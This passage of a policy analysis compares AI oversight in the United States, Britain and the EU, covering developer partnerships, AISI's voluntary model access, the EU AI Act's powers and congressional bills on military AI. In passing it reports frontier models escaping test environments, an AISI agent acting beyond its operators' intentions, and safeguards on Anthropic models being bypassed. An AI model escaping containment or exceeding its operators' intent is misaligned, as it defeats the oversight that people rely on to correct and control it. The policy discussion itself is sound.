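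The government's dependence on the models it tests could matter more later. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test top models thoroughly. If it comes to rely on the same models for codebreaking and cyber defence, holding one back would hamper the agency's own work.

### What officials learn by using a model

Officials who use a model on real networks can see which flaws it finds, how often it is wrong and how much expertise a user needs, whereas a regulator who only reads a developer's reports has to trust the developer's choice of tests. Such direct experience may already have influenced policy. Trump signed the June order, which concentrates on cyber capabilities, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The briefings and the NSA's reported use of the model are a plausible reason for the change of approach. Senator Mark Warner, quoted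 by Newsday, described the change as redoing something the administration had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

Ordinary use leaves large gaps in this knowledge. The security agencies learn most about the skills they need, so they may notice a leap in hacking ability long before a leap in the ability to help someone make a pathogen. Customers also usually get a model only after its developer has finished testing it, but the incidents that led to the accord happened during testing. CAISI sees some models earlier, but only those that developers choose to provide.

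Much of what officials learn also stays secret. The June order classifies the NSA's benchmark and directs officials to share the results with developers "as appropriate". It does not direct them to share the results with Congress, which would need that information to judge whether voluntary testing is enough.

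## Britain and the European Union compared

Britain, like the United States, tests frontier models only by agreement with their developers, and it has no general law on AI. Since 2025 its ministers have signed partnerships with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The European Union buys less from these companies directly, and it can inspect their models, restrict their sales and impose large fines. We would expect roughly this pattern if buying AI made governments reluctant to regulate it, but Britain and the EU also differ in size, economic policy and closeness to the United States.

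### Britain's agreements with developers

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) signed agreements with three AI developers in 2025. Anthropic's chief executive signed the first, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), in February. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) followed in July. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), the most detailed of the three, followed in December.

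| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legally binding | No | No | No |
| Money | No payment mentioned | No payment mentioned | Financial commitments ruled out |
| What the developer offered | Work on public services, safety research, data on how people use AI | Work on public services, possible investment in infrastructure, possible sharing of safety information | Priority access to models for government testers and to scientific tools for researchers, possible loan of engineers |
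| What the state offered | Joint work on public services and research | Help in finding uses for the models in government and business | Joint work on public services, automated laboratories and security |

The state promised little in return beyond its cooperation. It did not offer lighter regulation or guarantee a contract in any of the agreements, and it agreed with Google that taking part would "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in later competitions.

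A developer can still benefit, because officials who spend months exploring what Claude can do may write their later requirements with Claude in mind. In January 2026 DSIT chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic describes the project as building on its memorandum. This shows how a partnership without money can lead to work inside government, though it doesn't show favouritism, since Anthropic may have been the best choice.

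The UK government was using OpenAI's models before the company signed any agreement with it. Officials used GPT-4o in Consult, a tool that sorts responses to public consultations, according to the government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff would get ChatGPT.

The biggest known contracts are for the systems around the models. Google announced a £400 million deal in September 2025 to supply the Ministry of Defence with an air-gapped cloud. Palantir received a defence contract worth about £240 million without a competition at the end of that year. Since 2023 it has also held a contract worth up to £330 million for the National Health Service's data platform. Britain can therefore change models fairly easily but would still depend on American companies for the software that connects them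 to its data. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) reports that dozens of countries share this anxiety about "entrenched dependencies" and recommends that they build alternatives together.

### How the AI Security Institute gets access to models

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023, tests models before release if their developers let it. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that it has found dozens of vulnerabilities this way. But AISI cannot demand access to a model or delay its release. In an exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords complained that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. Anthropic may have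 fixed some of the flaws before the release, but AISI could not have required it to.

According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), Anthropic left AISI out of pre-release testing for the first time in September 2026, with a model called Mythos 5.1. About two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had examined them. A US official quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) said this was "because they're American companies".

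The White House reversed its position on about 11 October, 17 days after the Politico report and at least 32 days after Anthropic's decision became public. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. In an interview in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), he said he was "very confident" that testing would continue, but warned that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any arrangement would last.

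Being a customer did not protect Britain's access to the model. Anthropic withheld it even though the company had a partnership with the British government and was working on GOV.UK. Britain regained access by persuading the US government, and there is no sign that it threatened to cancel a contract. Its purchases are probably too small for such a threat to have worked.

DSIT, the department that agreed the three memoranda, also housed AISI at the time, as the campaign group PauseAI points out. In *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*, AISI called its own research agreement with Google an important part of the department's "new broader partnership". The department's memorandum with Google covers both priority access for AISI and a possible "Gemini for Government" offer, so a minister who annoys Google over one could put the other at risk. Narayan has also given the institute a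 role in growth, telling Parliament in March 2026 that it works to ensure AI "delivers on its potential for UK growth", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

In practice, AISI has been willing to give ministers bad news. Narayan (2026) told the Commons in *Artificial intelligence update* that AISI had disclosed an incident in which one of its own AI agents did things its operators had not intended. On 29 November, AISI warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Its staff seem to speak freely, but no statute protects their independence or access if a later minister wants less criticism of a partner.

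### The delayed AI bill

Before winning the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. A speaker in a Lords debate complained that the plan had "stalled" by January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Ministers defended the delay by arguing that regulators should supervise nearly all AI where people use it, a position Narayan restated in April in an answer published by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A health regulator, for example, checks an AI tool in a hospital, and a financial regulator checks one in a bank. This is sensible for most AI, but it doesn't answer the case for Labour's original promise, which concerned a handful of developers, because a health regulator cannot stop a model from escaping a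 laboratory's test environment.

Burnham took office in July 2026 and gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table. His advisers had told the Financial Times that they wanted to move away from a "US-centric" AI strategy (UnHerd, 2026). In September, Burnham called at the United Nations for "a single set of global principles and standards", hours after Trump, also at the UN, had promised to resist such efforts (Hits Radio, *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). But at the time his government had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory measures before models are released (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*).

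Narayan then gave a different reason for not legislating. He said at Labour's conference that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer that trains on their work without permission, but that is different from a ban on training. Narayan also overlooks the main danger to Britain, which comes from models built abroad and used there.

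Two parliamentary committees wanted legislation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticised the patchy state of the law and called for immediate action. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain a model, compel incident reports or halt a release. The government responded to the human rights committee on 20 November by stressing the work of existing regulators.

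On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He proposed a Manchester Compact among the countries of the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The UK government's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the compact's four aims as human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and beneficial use. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

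When asked about an AI bill, Burnham did not promise one and indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting for the G20 summit, due in November 2027, could delay a law by at least another year, although he accepted that governments might need to act sooner. His immediate legislation is a cyber security bill that would make essential services, data centres and some IT suppliers report serious attacks within 24 hours. He acknowledged that it does not cover the wider problems of AI.

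### Whether the partnerships explain the delay

Critics have mostly described OpenAI's motive. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* sets out the argument that regulators will be more inclined to favour the company if they depend on its tools. Critics also worry about personal ties. Matt Clifford wrote the government's 2025 plan for adopting AI, advised the previous prime minister and later took a role at Anthropic. The chair of a Commons committee raised this as a conflict of interest in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026).

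Ministers deny that they must choose between using AI and making it safe. One told MPs that people too often think of "trade-offs" between the two and that the public will adopt AI only if they trust it (UK Parliament). That may be true of safety in general, but this is no reason to expect voluntary testing to earn more trust than a law.

Burnham's account of his talks with developers counts against the critics. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham said that some people in the companies, including Anthropic, had told him governments needed to intervene, and that "even they are becoming worried". At least in this case, closeness to developers seems to have made a prime minister more concerned. Liam Byrne, the MP questioning him, was less trusting and pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator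 had published about its safety work. Developers may also prefer a slow international agreement to a British law that would bind them next year.

No public document shows that a minister delayed the bill to protect a partnership. AISI's dependence on voluntary access is a more plausible cause of the delay than government purchases. AISI can do its job only if developers cooperate, so ministers have a reason to avoid upsetting them even if departments buy nothing. A law giving AISI a right of access would remove that reason, but passing it would risk the companies' goodwill.

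### The Commission's powers over frontier developers

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

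The Commission can first ask a developer for documents. If these are not enough, it can examine the model, appoint outside experts and demand technical access, including to source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so even without counting the final quarter, a fine imposed in 2027 could reach about $1 billion, ten times what the company could have received in a year from the Pentagon's July 2025 award.

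The Commission may soon use these powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed the escapes from test environments that preceded the White House accord. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they test and contain their models.

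The companies may have a legal defence, because the Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers cited by The Next Web think this puts the incidents beyond the Commission's reach. The defence would be weaker if an agent ran on a model that the company was already selling in Europe. The defence would also expose a serious weakness in the law, because some of the most dangerous accidents may happen before a model is on sale.

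The Commission has also applied other laws to a frontier developer's products. In January 2026 it opened an investigation of X under the EU's rules for online platforms, over sexualised images made with Grok.

### Europe's dependence on American suppliers

European governments also rely on American technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European cloud market in 2025, according to the research firm Synergy, and European providers had about 15 per cent. The European Parliament uses Claude to help people search its archives. In September 2025 SAP, a German software company, and OpenAI announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run on Microsoft's technology.

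An independent supervisor has nevertheless changed how the Commission uses one of these products. In March 2024 the EU's data protection supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules, and ordered it to stop some transfers of data abroad. The Commission challenged the order in court but also changed its contract and settings, and in July 2025 the supervisor found that the Commission had complied. The Commission kept the software and got better terms because the supervisor did not answer to the officials who had bought it.

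Fear of American sanctions has strengthened the case for buying from European suppliers. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had cut off services to the court itself. The court later decided to move to European open-source software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein had by then moved more than 40,000 mailboxes away from Microsoft.

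The Commission opened a tender for "sovereign" cloud services in October 2025, worth up to €180 million over six years, and published a strategy that encouraged public bodies to buy European AI. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, to run its models on French infrastructure. The Commission's tender, at up to €30 million a year, is still small compared with the roughly $940 million a year that the US Department of Veterans Affairs has committed to Microsoft alone.

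Buying AI from European companies could give governments a new reason to regulate those companies leniently. In late 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most capable models, partly to protect Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha. They hoped these companies would grow, but neither was yet a large supplier. If European armies come to depend on Mistral, their governments will have a stronger reason to shield it from regulation.

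### What the comparison suggests about buying and regulating

| | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | The Commission can compel access, but developers do not need its approval to release a model |
| Serious incidents | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports for models with systemic risk |
| Power to stop a frontier model | No specific power | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
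| Who deals with developers | One department signed partnerships, housed the testers and was responsible for the bill | The Commission regulates, while national governments do most of the buying |

The last row may matter more than how much each side buys. A French minister who wants to keep an AI supplier happy can lobby the Commission to drop an investigation but cannot order it to. In Britain the same secretary of state could sign a partnership and decide when to introduce a bill. Burnham's reorganisation did not clearly separate these jobs. Narayan now serves in both the Cabinet Office and a new department that covers business, trade and science.

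One advantage of Britain's approach is that AISI has often seen models before their public release, while the EU's strongest powers apply once a model is on the market. A government could have both early access and legal powers, and the Commons business committee wants AISI's access put into law. But a British law could not by itself have prevented the loss of access in September, because Anthropic would have had to choose between a British order and a request from the US government.

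The timing makes it unlikely that purchases caused the difference. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and negotiators agreed its rules for general-purpose models in December 2023, when European governments had bought very little frontier AI. Britain's preference for voluntary arrangements also predates the Anthropic memorandum. Its Conservative government decided against a new AI law in a white paper of March 2023, almost two years earlier.

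Britain had other reasons to hold back. It wanted investment, and when it announced the Google DeepMind partnership it boasted of more than £24 billion in private commitments to British technology in a single month (UK government (2025)). It credited these to a technology pact with the United States, in which both governments promised to promote American and British AI exports and link their testing institutes (White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*). Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expected the pact to influence British regulation. A minister who feared losing that investment or angering Trump would have delayed the bill even if no department used Claude or ChatGPT. Britain is also willing to regulate a supplier it depends on, since its competition authority has proposed new oversight of Microsoft's business software.

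The EU is under similar pressure from industry and Washington, and it has made some concessions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. But a developer that refuses to comply with EU law risks losing a market of about 450 million people. Britain has about 70 million, so it would have less power over frontier developers even if it bought nothing from them.

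## Proposals to put limits on government AI use into law

The United States still relies mostly on contracts to decide what soldiers and officials may do with a frontier model. The parties can rewrite those terms without public debate, as Jessica Tillipman objected. Since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026, members of Congress have proposed laws that would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

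### Bills on weapons, surveillance and retaliation

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced one of the narrowest proposals in March, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI:

- to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States "without an individualized, articulable legal basis"
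- to apply lethal force with autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision"

The defence secretary could waive only the weapons ban, for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify to Congress that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the weapon was no more likely than a trained operator to do something the commander did not intend.

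According to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*, the Pentagon had told Anthropic that Pentagon guidelines already prohibit mass surveillance with AI and autonomous decisions to kill. If so, the bill would place few new limits on the military and would mainly stop a later secretary from quietly changing the guidelines. Some critics think the bill is too weak. One told Responsible Statecraft, in *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, that leaving "appropriate" undefined was a loophole likely to make the law meaningless, although another considered the exceptions very strict.

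Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* compares Slotkin's bill with several that followed in May and June:

| Sponsors | Main provisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Kirsten Gillibrand | No AI for targeting or launching nuclear weapons, mass domestic surveillance or offensive fully autonomous weapons | No co-sponsors at first, parts planned as amendments |
| Chris Coons and Jack Reed | Rules for buying, testing and using AI weapons, with exemptions for some systems judged safer than the alternatives | Basis of the Senate committee's defence bill |
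| Adam Schiff | A named commander answerable for each engagement or class of engagements, and testing whatever the contract form | Committee adopted a similar rule on the chain of command |
| Mark Kelly, with Suhas Subramanyam in the House | Records of targeting decisions, and weapons that operators can understand | Committee adopted substantial parts |

Schiff's rule on testing matters because Other Transaction agreements are exempt from many of the usual purchasing requirements. A bipartisan Senate bill reported in October would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Another bill, S. 4656, covers "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception, evasion of safeguards and automated AI research (GovInfo). GSA's civilian purchasing clause has no comparable requirement.

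Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, proposed an amendment to the Defense Production Act. In a statement on Capitol Releases, he said it would stop agencies from retaliating against developers of high-risk technologies who "seek to limit the deployment of their technology" to reduce risks to Americans. The House Financial Services Committee rejected it by 25 votes to 16 on 4 March, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026).

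The committee's Republican chairman, French Hill, argued that agencies will always buy technology for uses somebody dislikes, and that this does not make them retaliatory. His colleague Warren Davidson thought the amendment premature because Congress had not yet worked out its policy on AI. Liccardo had accepted part of Hill's point, saying in a speech published in his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon's Misguided AI Posture* (2026) that the government could ignore a developer's advice or choose another company, but should not punish the developer.

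A more precise amendment could meet Hill's objection. It would let any agency stop buying from a company, but would bar officials from cutting the company off from other agencies or from contractors' private business for openly requesting a contract term. Judge Lin made roughly this distinction in Anthropic's case.

### The defence authorisation acts

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so sponsors of smaller bills try to attach them to it. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, bans some foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, analyse the duties it places on the Pentagon:

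| Section | Duty | Deadline | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Tell Congress about each waiver of the autonomous weapons policy | 30 days after the waiver | No update if the waiver lasts longer than expected |
| 1513 | Set security standards for AI contractors | Progress report by June 2026 | The Pentagon weighs security against the cost of delay |
| 1533 | Write a framework for assessing models and guidelines for buying them | Framework by June 2027, assessments by January 2028 | Compulsory assessments cover only systems with at least 500 users a year |
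| 1535 | Set up a senior committee to plan for advanced AI | Report by 31 January 2027 | No staff or budget of its own |

The 500-user threshold could exclude some of the most dangerous uses. The Pentagon would have to assess an email assistant used by a whole headquarters, but might not have to assess a model that 40 planners used to choose targets. The deadlines are also long for frontier AI. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began, and two courts ruled on its consequences, before the assessment framework was due.

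On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for fiscal year 2027 with much stricter rules. Commanders would have to be able to supervise AI weapons, intervene and stop them. The Pentagon would have to test the weapons in realistic conditions, keep records of how they select targets and log failures and near misses. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Republican majority accepted this text, and the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

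According to Just Security, the Senate draft includes Slotkin's three bans but not her waiver. Liang considers the draft's protection against domestic surveillance less specific than the protection in the other Democratic senators' bills. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, which it directs to set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and to update its autonomous weapons policy within a year.

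The bills include purchasing measures to promote competition among AI suppliers. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the Senate text published on Bill Sponsor, also has sections on supply chain risk information and reporting of Other Transactions.

On 14 July a motion to open debate on the Senate's bill won 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The bill covers all of defence policy, so the vote is a poor guide to senators' views on AI. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) could compare it only with the Senate committee's text. Negotiators from both chambers normally settle the differences, and they could drop any of these provisions.

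### What the November elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democratic committee chairs will decide which bills get a hearing, and they can summon Pentagon officials to explain missed deadlines. The chairs will also receive the Pentagon's report on advanced AI at the end of January.

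An amendment like Liccardo's, which failed on party lines, would have a much better chance in committee. It would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house, and most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate. The NDAA offers some protection against a veto because it also authorises military pay and equipment, though Trump vetoed that year's bill in December 2020 and Congress overrode him.

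If the 2027 act is unfinished in January, the new majority will write it. Republicans therefore have a reason to settle in December, and Democrats can ask for more in return.

### Limits that bind every supplier and agency

When only contracts limit how the government uses AI, an official refused by one developer can turn to another. Statutory limits would fix this weakness, because developers could no longer win business by permitting a use that Congress had banned.

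Slotkin's version is weak on enforcement. It creates no penalty, inspector or right to sue, so enforcement would fall to existing inspectors general and congressional committees, which already have trouble seeing what happens on classified networks. It also applies only to the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security would need a separate law.

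Testing would be the main expense. The Senate draft assigns much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon proposed to cut by two-thirds this year, according to Liang.

The strongest objection is that a law could make the armed forces slower than an enemy with no such rules. In his January memo, Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Congress also changes laws slowly, while models change every few months. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that detailed rules expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit them.

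Some proposed limits would cause very little delay. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a "five-second rule" to give people a minimum time to consider an AI weapon's proposed action, according to Axios. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran. At five seconds each, one person could consider 1,000 targets in about 83 minutes. That delay is trivial for an army, but five seconds is too short to check much.

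The error standard in Slotkin's waiver has a different problem, which is that it limits the rate of mistakes but not the number. Suppose people and a machine each misidentify 10 per cent of targets. If people can process 100 targets a day and the machine processes 1,000, people make 10 mistakes a day and the machine makes 100, but the machine still meets the standard. Congress would need to consider the expected number of mistakes as well as the rate.

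### A public register of decisions

Outsiders often cannot ask about a dangerous use of AI because they do not know that anybody approved it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that officials or managers be required to make a written record of every consequential decision about frontier AI before they act. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The officials or managers would add the outcome later.

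An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary naming the person responsible. Secrecy rules would apply "to the content, never to the existence of the record". The paper is mainly about AI companies and proposes that they begin voluntarily, but it raises the same questions for governments that use the models.

In the United States, inspectors general could read the records and GAO could check that agencies were keeping them. Neither has the power to order an agency to stop, which the paper proposes giving to the supervisor.

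The amount of work a register requires depends on what counts as a decision. If a department approves 500 new uses a year and each record takes a day, the register would need about two full-time staff. Recording each of 1,000 targets a day would be unworkable. Officials could instead record the decision to let a system propose targets under particular rules. They normally make that decision before the fighting starts, so recording it would hardly slow an operation.

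Secrecy is a more serious objection, because the existence of a record can reveal a plan. A new entry from the command responsible for Latin America, published days before the raid on Nicolás Maduro, might have warned him. Agencies could publish entries in batches after a delay and show the most sensitive ones only to Congress. The paper would let the supervisor omit details from public reports for a stated reason and period, so a delay would fit its proposal better than a permanent exemption.

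Officials could also make the register a formality by recording objections after a decision, too late to change it. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that naming someone on a record achieves nothing unless that person faces consequences for a bad decision.

### Conditions on AI budgets

Agencies can ignore a reporting duty with few consequences. By the end of June 2026, no public document showed whether the Pentagon had set up its committee on advanced AI, which was due on 1 April. Congress can respond by withholding money.

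Congress could withhold part of an office's budget until the office had tested its AI models or opened its logs to inspectors. The Senate's 2027 defence bill uses a similar condition, letting the Air Force secretary's office spend only 85 per cent of its travel budget until he delivers a strategy for maintaining Minuteman III nuclear missiles. For AI, the spending committees would set the condition, and agency finance officials, who may not legally spend money Congress has withheld, would apply it. GAO could audit the result.

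A funding condition costs little to administer, but the Pentagon could avoid one that was too narrow. If Congress withheld 15 per cent of the money for the July 2025 developer awards, or at most $60 million a year, the Pentagon could buy the same models through a prime contractor with money from another programme. That is a tiny fraction of the $1.07 trillion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The condition would have to cover use of the models, whichever budget the money came from.

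The military's best objection is that soldiers could lose a tool they need because an official in Washington filed a report late. Withholding travel money avoids this, since it inconveniences the officials responsible and leaves the tool running. However, an office can satisfy such a condition with a poor report, so Congress should ask for something it can check, such as test results. New spending conditions also depend on Congress passing a new budget, because stopgap funding normally continues the previous year's terms. The armed forces spent all of fiscal year 2025 on stopgap funding.

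### Portability and a second supplier

A portability law would address lock-in by requiring agencies to keep their prompts, training examples, logs and agents' memory in a form they could move to another system. For important work, agencies would also have to keep a second developer's model tested and ready. A similar rule in the Senate bill would have the Pentagon buy some military space systems from competing vendors using compatible interfaces "to the greatest extent practicable".

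The administration has less reason to oppose this design than the others because Trump already told the security agencies, in his June memorandum, to bring in advanced models quickly "from multiple vendors". Contracting officers would enforce the rule when they signed or renewed a contract, and GAO could check whether the second model worked.

If a large department needs 600 working days of staff time to retest its automated tasks on a backup model, retesting for two new versions a year would take about five full-time staff. The department would also have to pay for a second contract. Small agencies could not afford this, so the duty to keep a tested backup might apply only to large or critical systems.

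Commanders could reasonably object that a second model wastes money and time when one developer is far ahead, especially if security officials need months to approve it. A second model also creates a safety problem, because an official could use it for requests the first one refuses. Portability therefore needs to be paired with statutory limits, and it would have to cover more than models. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* points out that Palantir owns the Maven system and licenses it to the Army, so the Army could replace the model inside Maven and still depend on Palantir.

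### One search under three kinds of rule

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence office buys a year of location records for a million American phones. It has no suspect and no warrant, but it asks a model to list everyone who attended three particular protests.

| | Anthropic's usage policy | "Any lawful use" clause | Slotkin's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the office run the search? | No, because it is mass surveillance | Yes, if government lawyers consider it legal | No, because there is no legal basis for each person |
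| Could it use another company's model? | Yes, if that company allows it | It has no need to | No |
| Who can relax the rule? | Anthropic | Government lawyers, by reading the law differently | Congress |
| Who might discover a search that broke the rule? | Perhaps nobody, since Anthropic cannot see the prompts | Inspectors, if the lawyers were wrong | Inspectors, if they can read the logs |

Claude might refuse the request under the usage policy, but Anthropic would probably never find out. If it did, it could decline to supply the next version, and the office could switch to Grok. The search would probably go ahead under an "any lawful use" clause, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's lawyers have already approved buying such data without a warrant. Even OpenAI's amended clause on purchased data might not stop the search.

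Slotkin's ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used", so the office could not justify searching records by arguing that it had bought them. A separate sentence forbids using AI solely to monitor activities protected by the First Amendment, such as peaceful protest. The office could still look for one named suspect if it had a specific legal reason.

The bill's ban would have several gaps. It protects people "in the United States", so it would not cover an American living in Paris. The FBI could run the same search, and the Pentagon could run it with software that does not count as AI. The ban's scope might also depend on whether the final act keeps the words about the data's origin or uses the Senate committee's less specific text.

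A statute would also change what existing contracts allow. If Congress banned a type of search, that search would no longer be a "lawful use", and every supplier contract that permits "lawful use" would exclude it without renegotiation. Emil Michael argued that companies should not impose limits beyond those Congress has passed, but that objection would not apply to a ban Congress itself had enacted.
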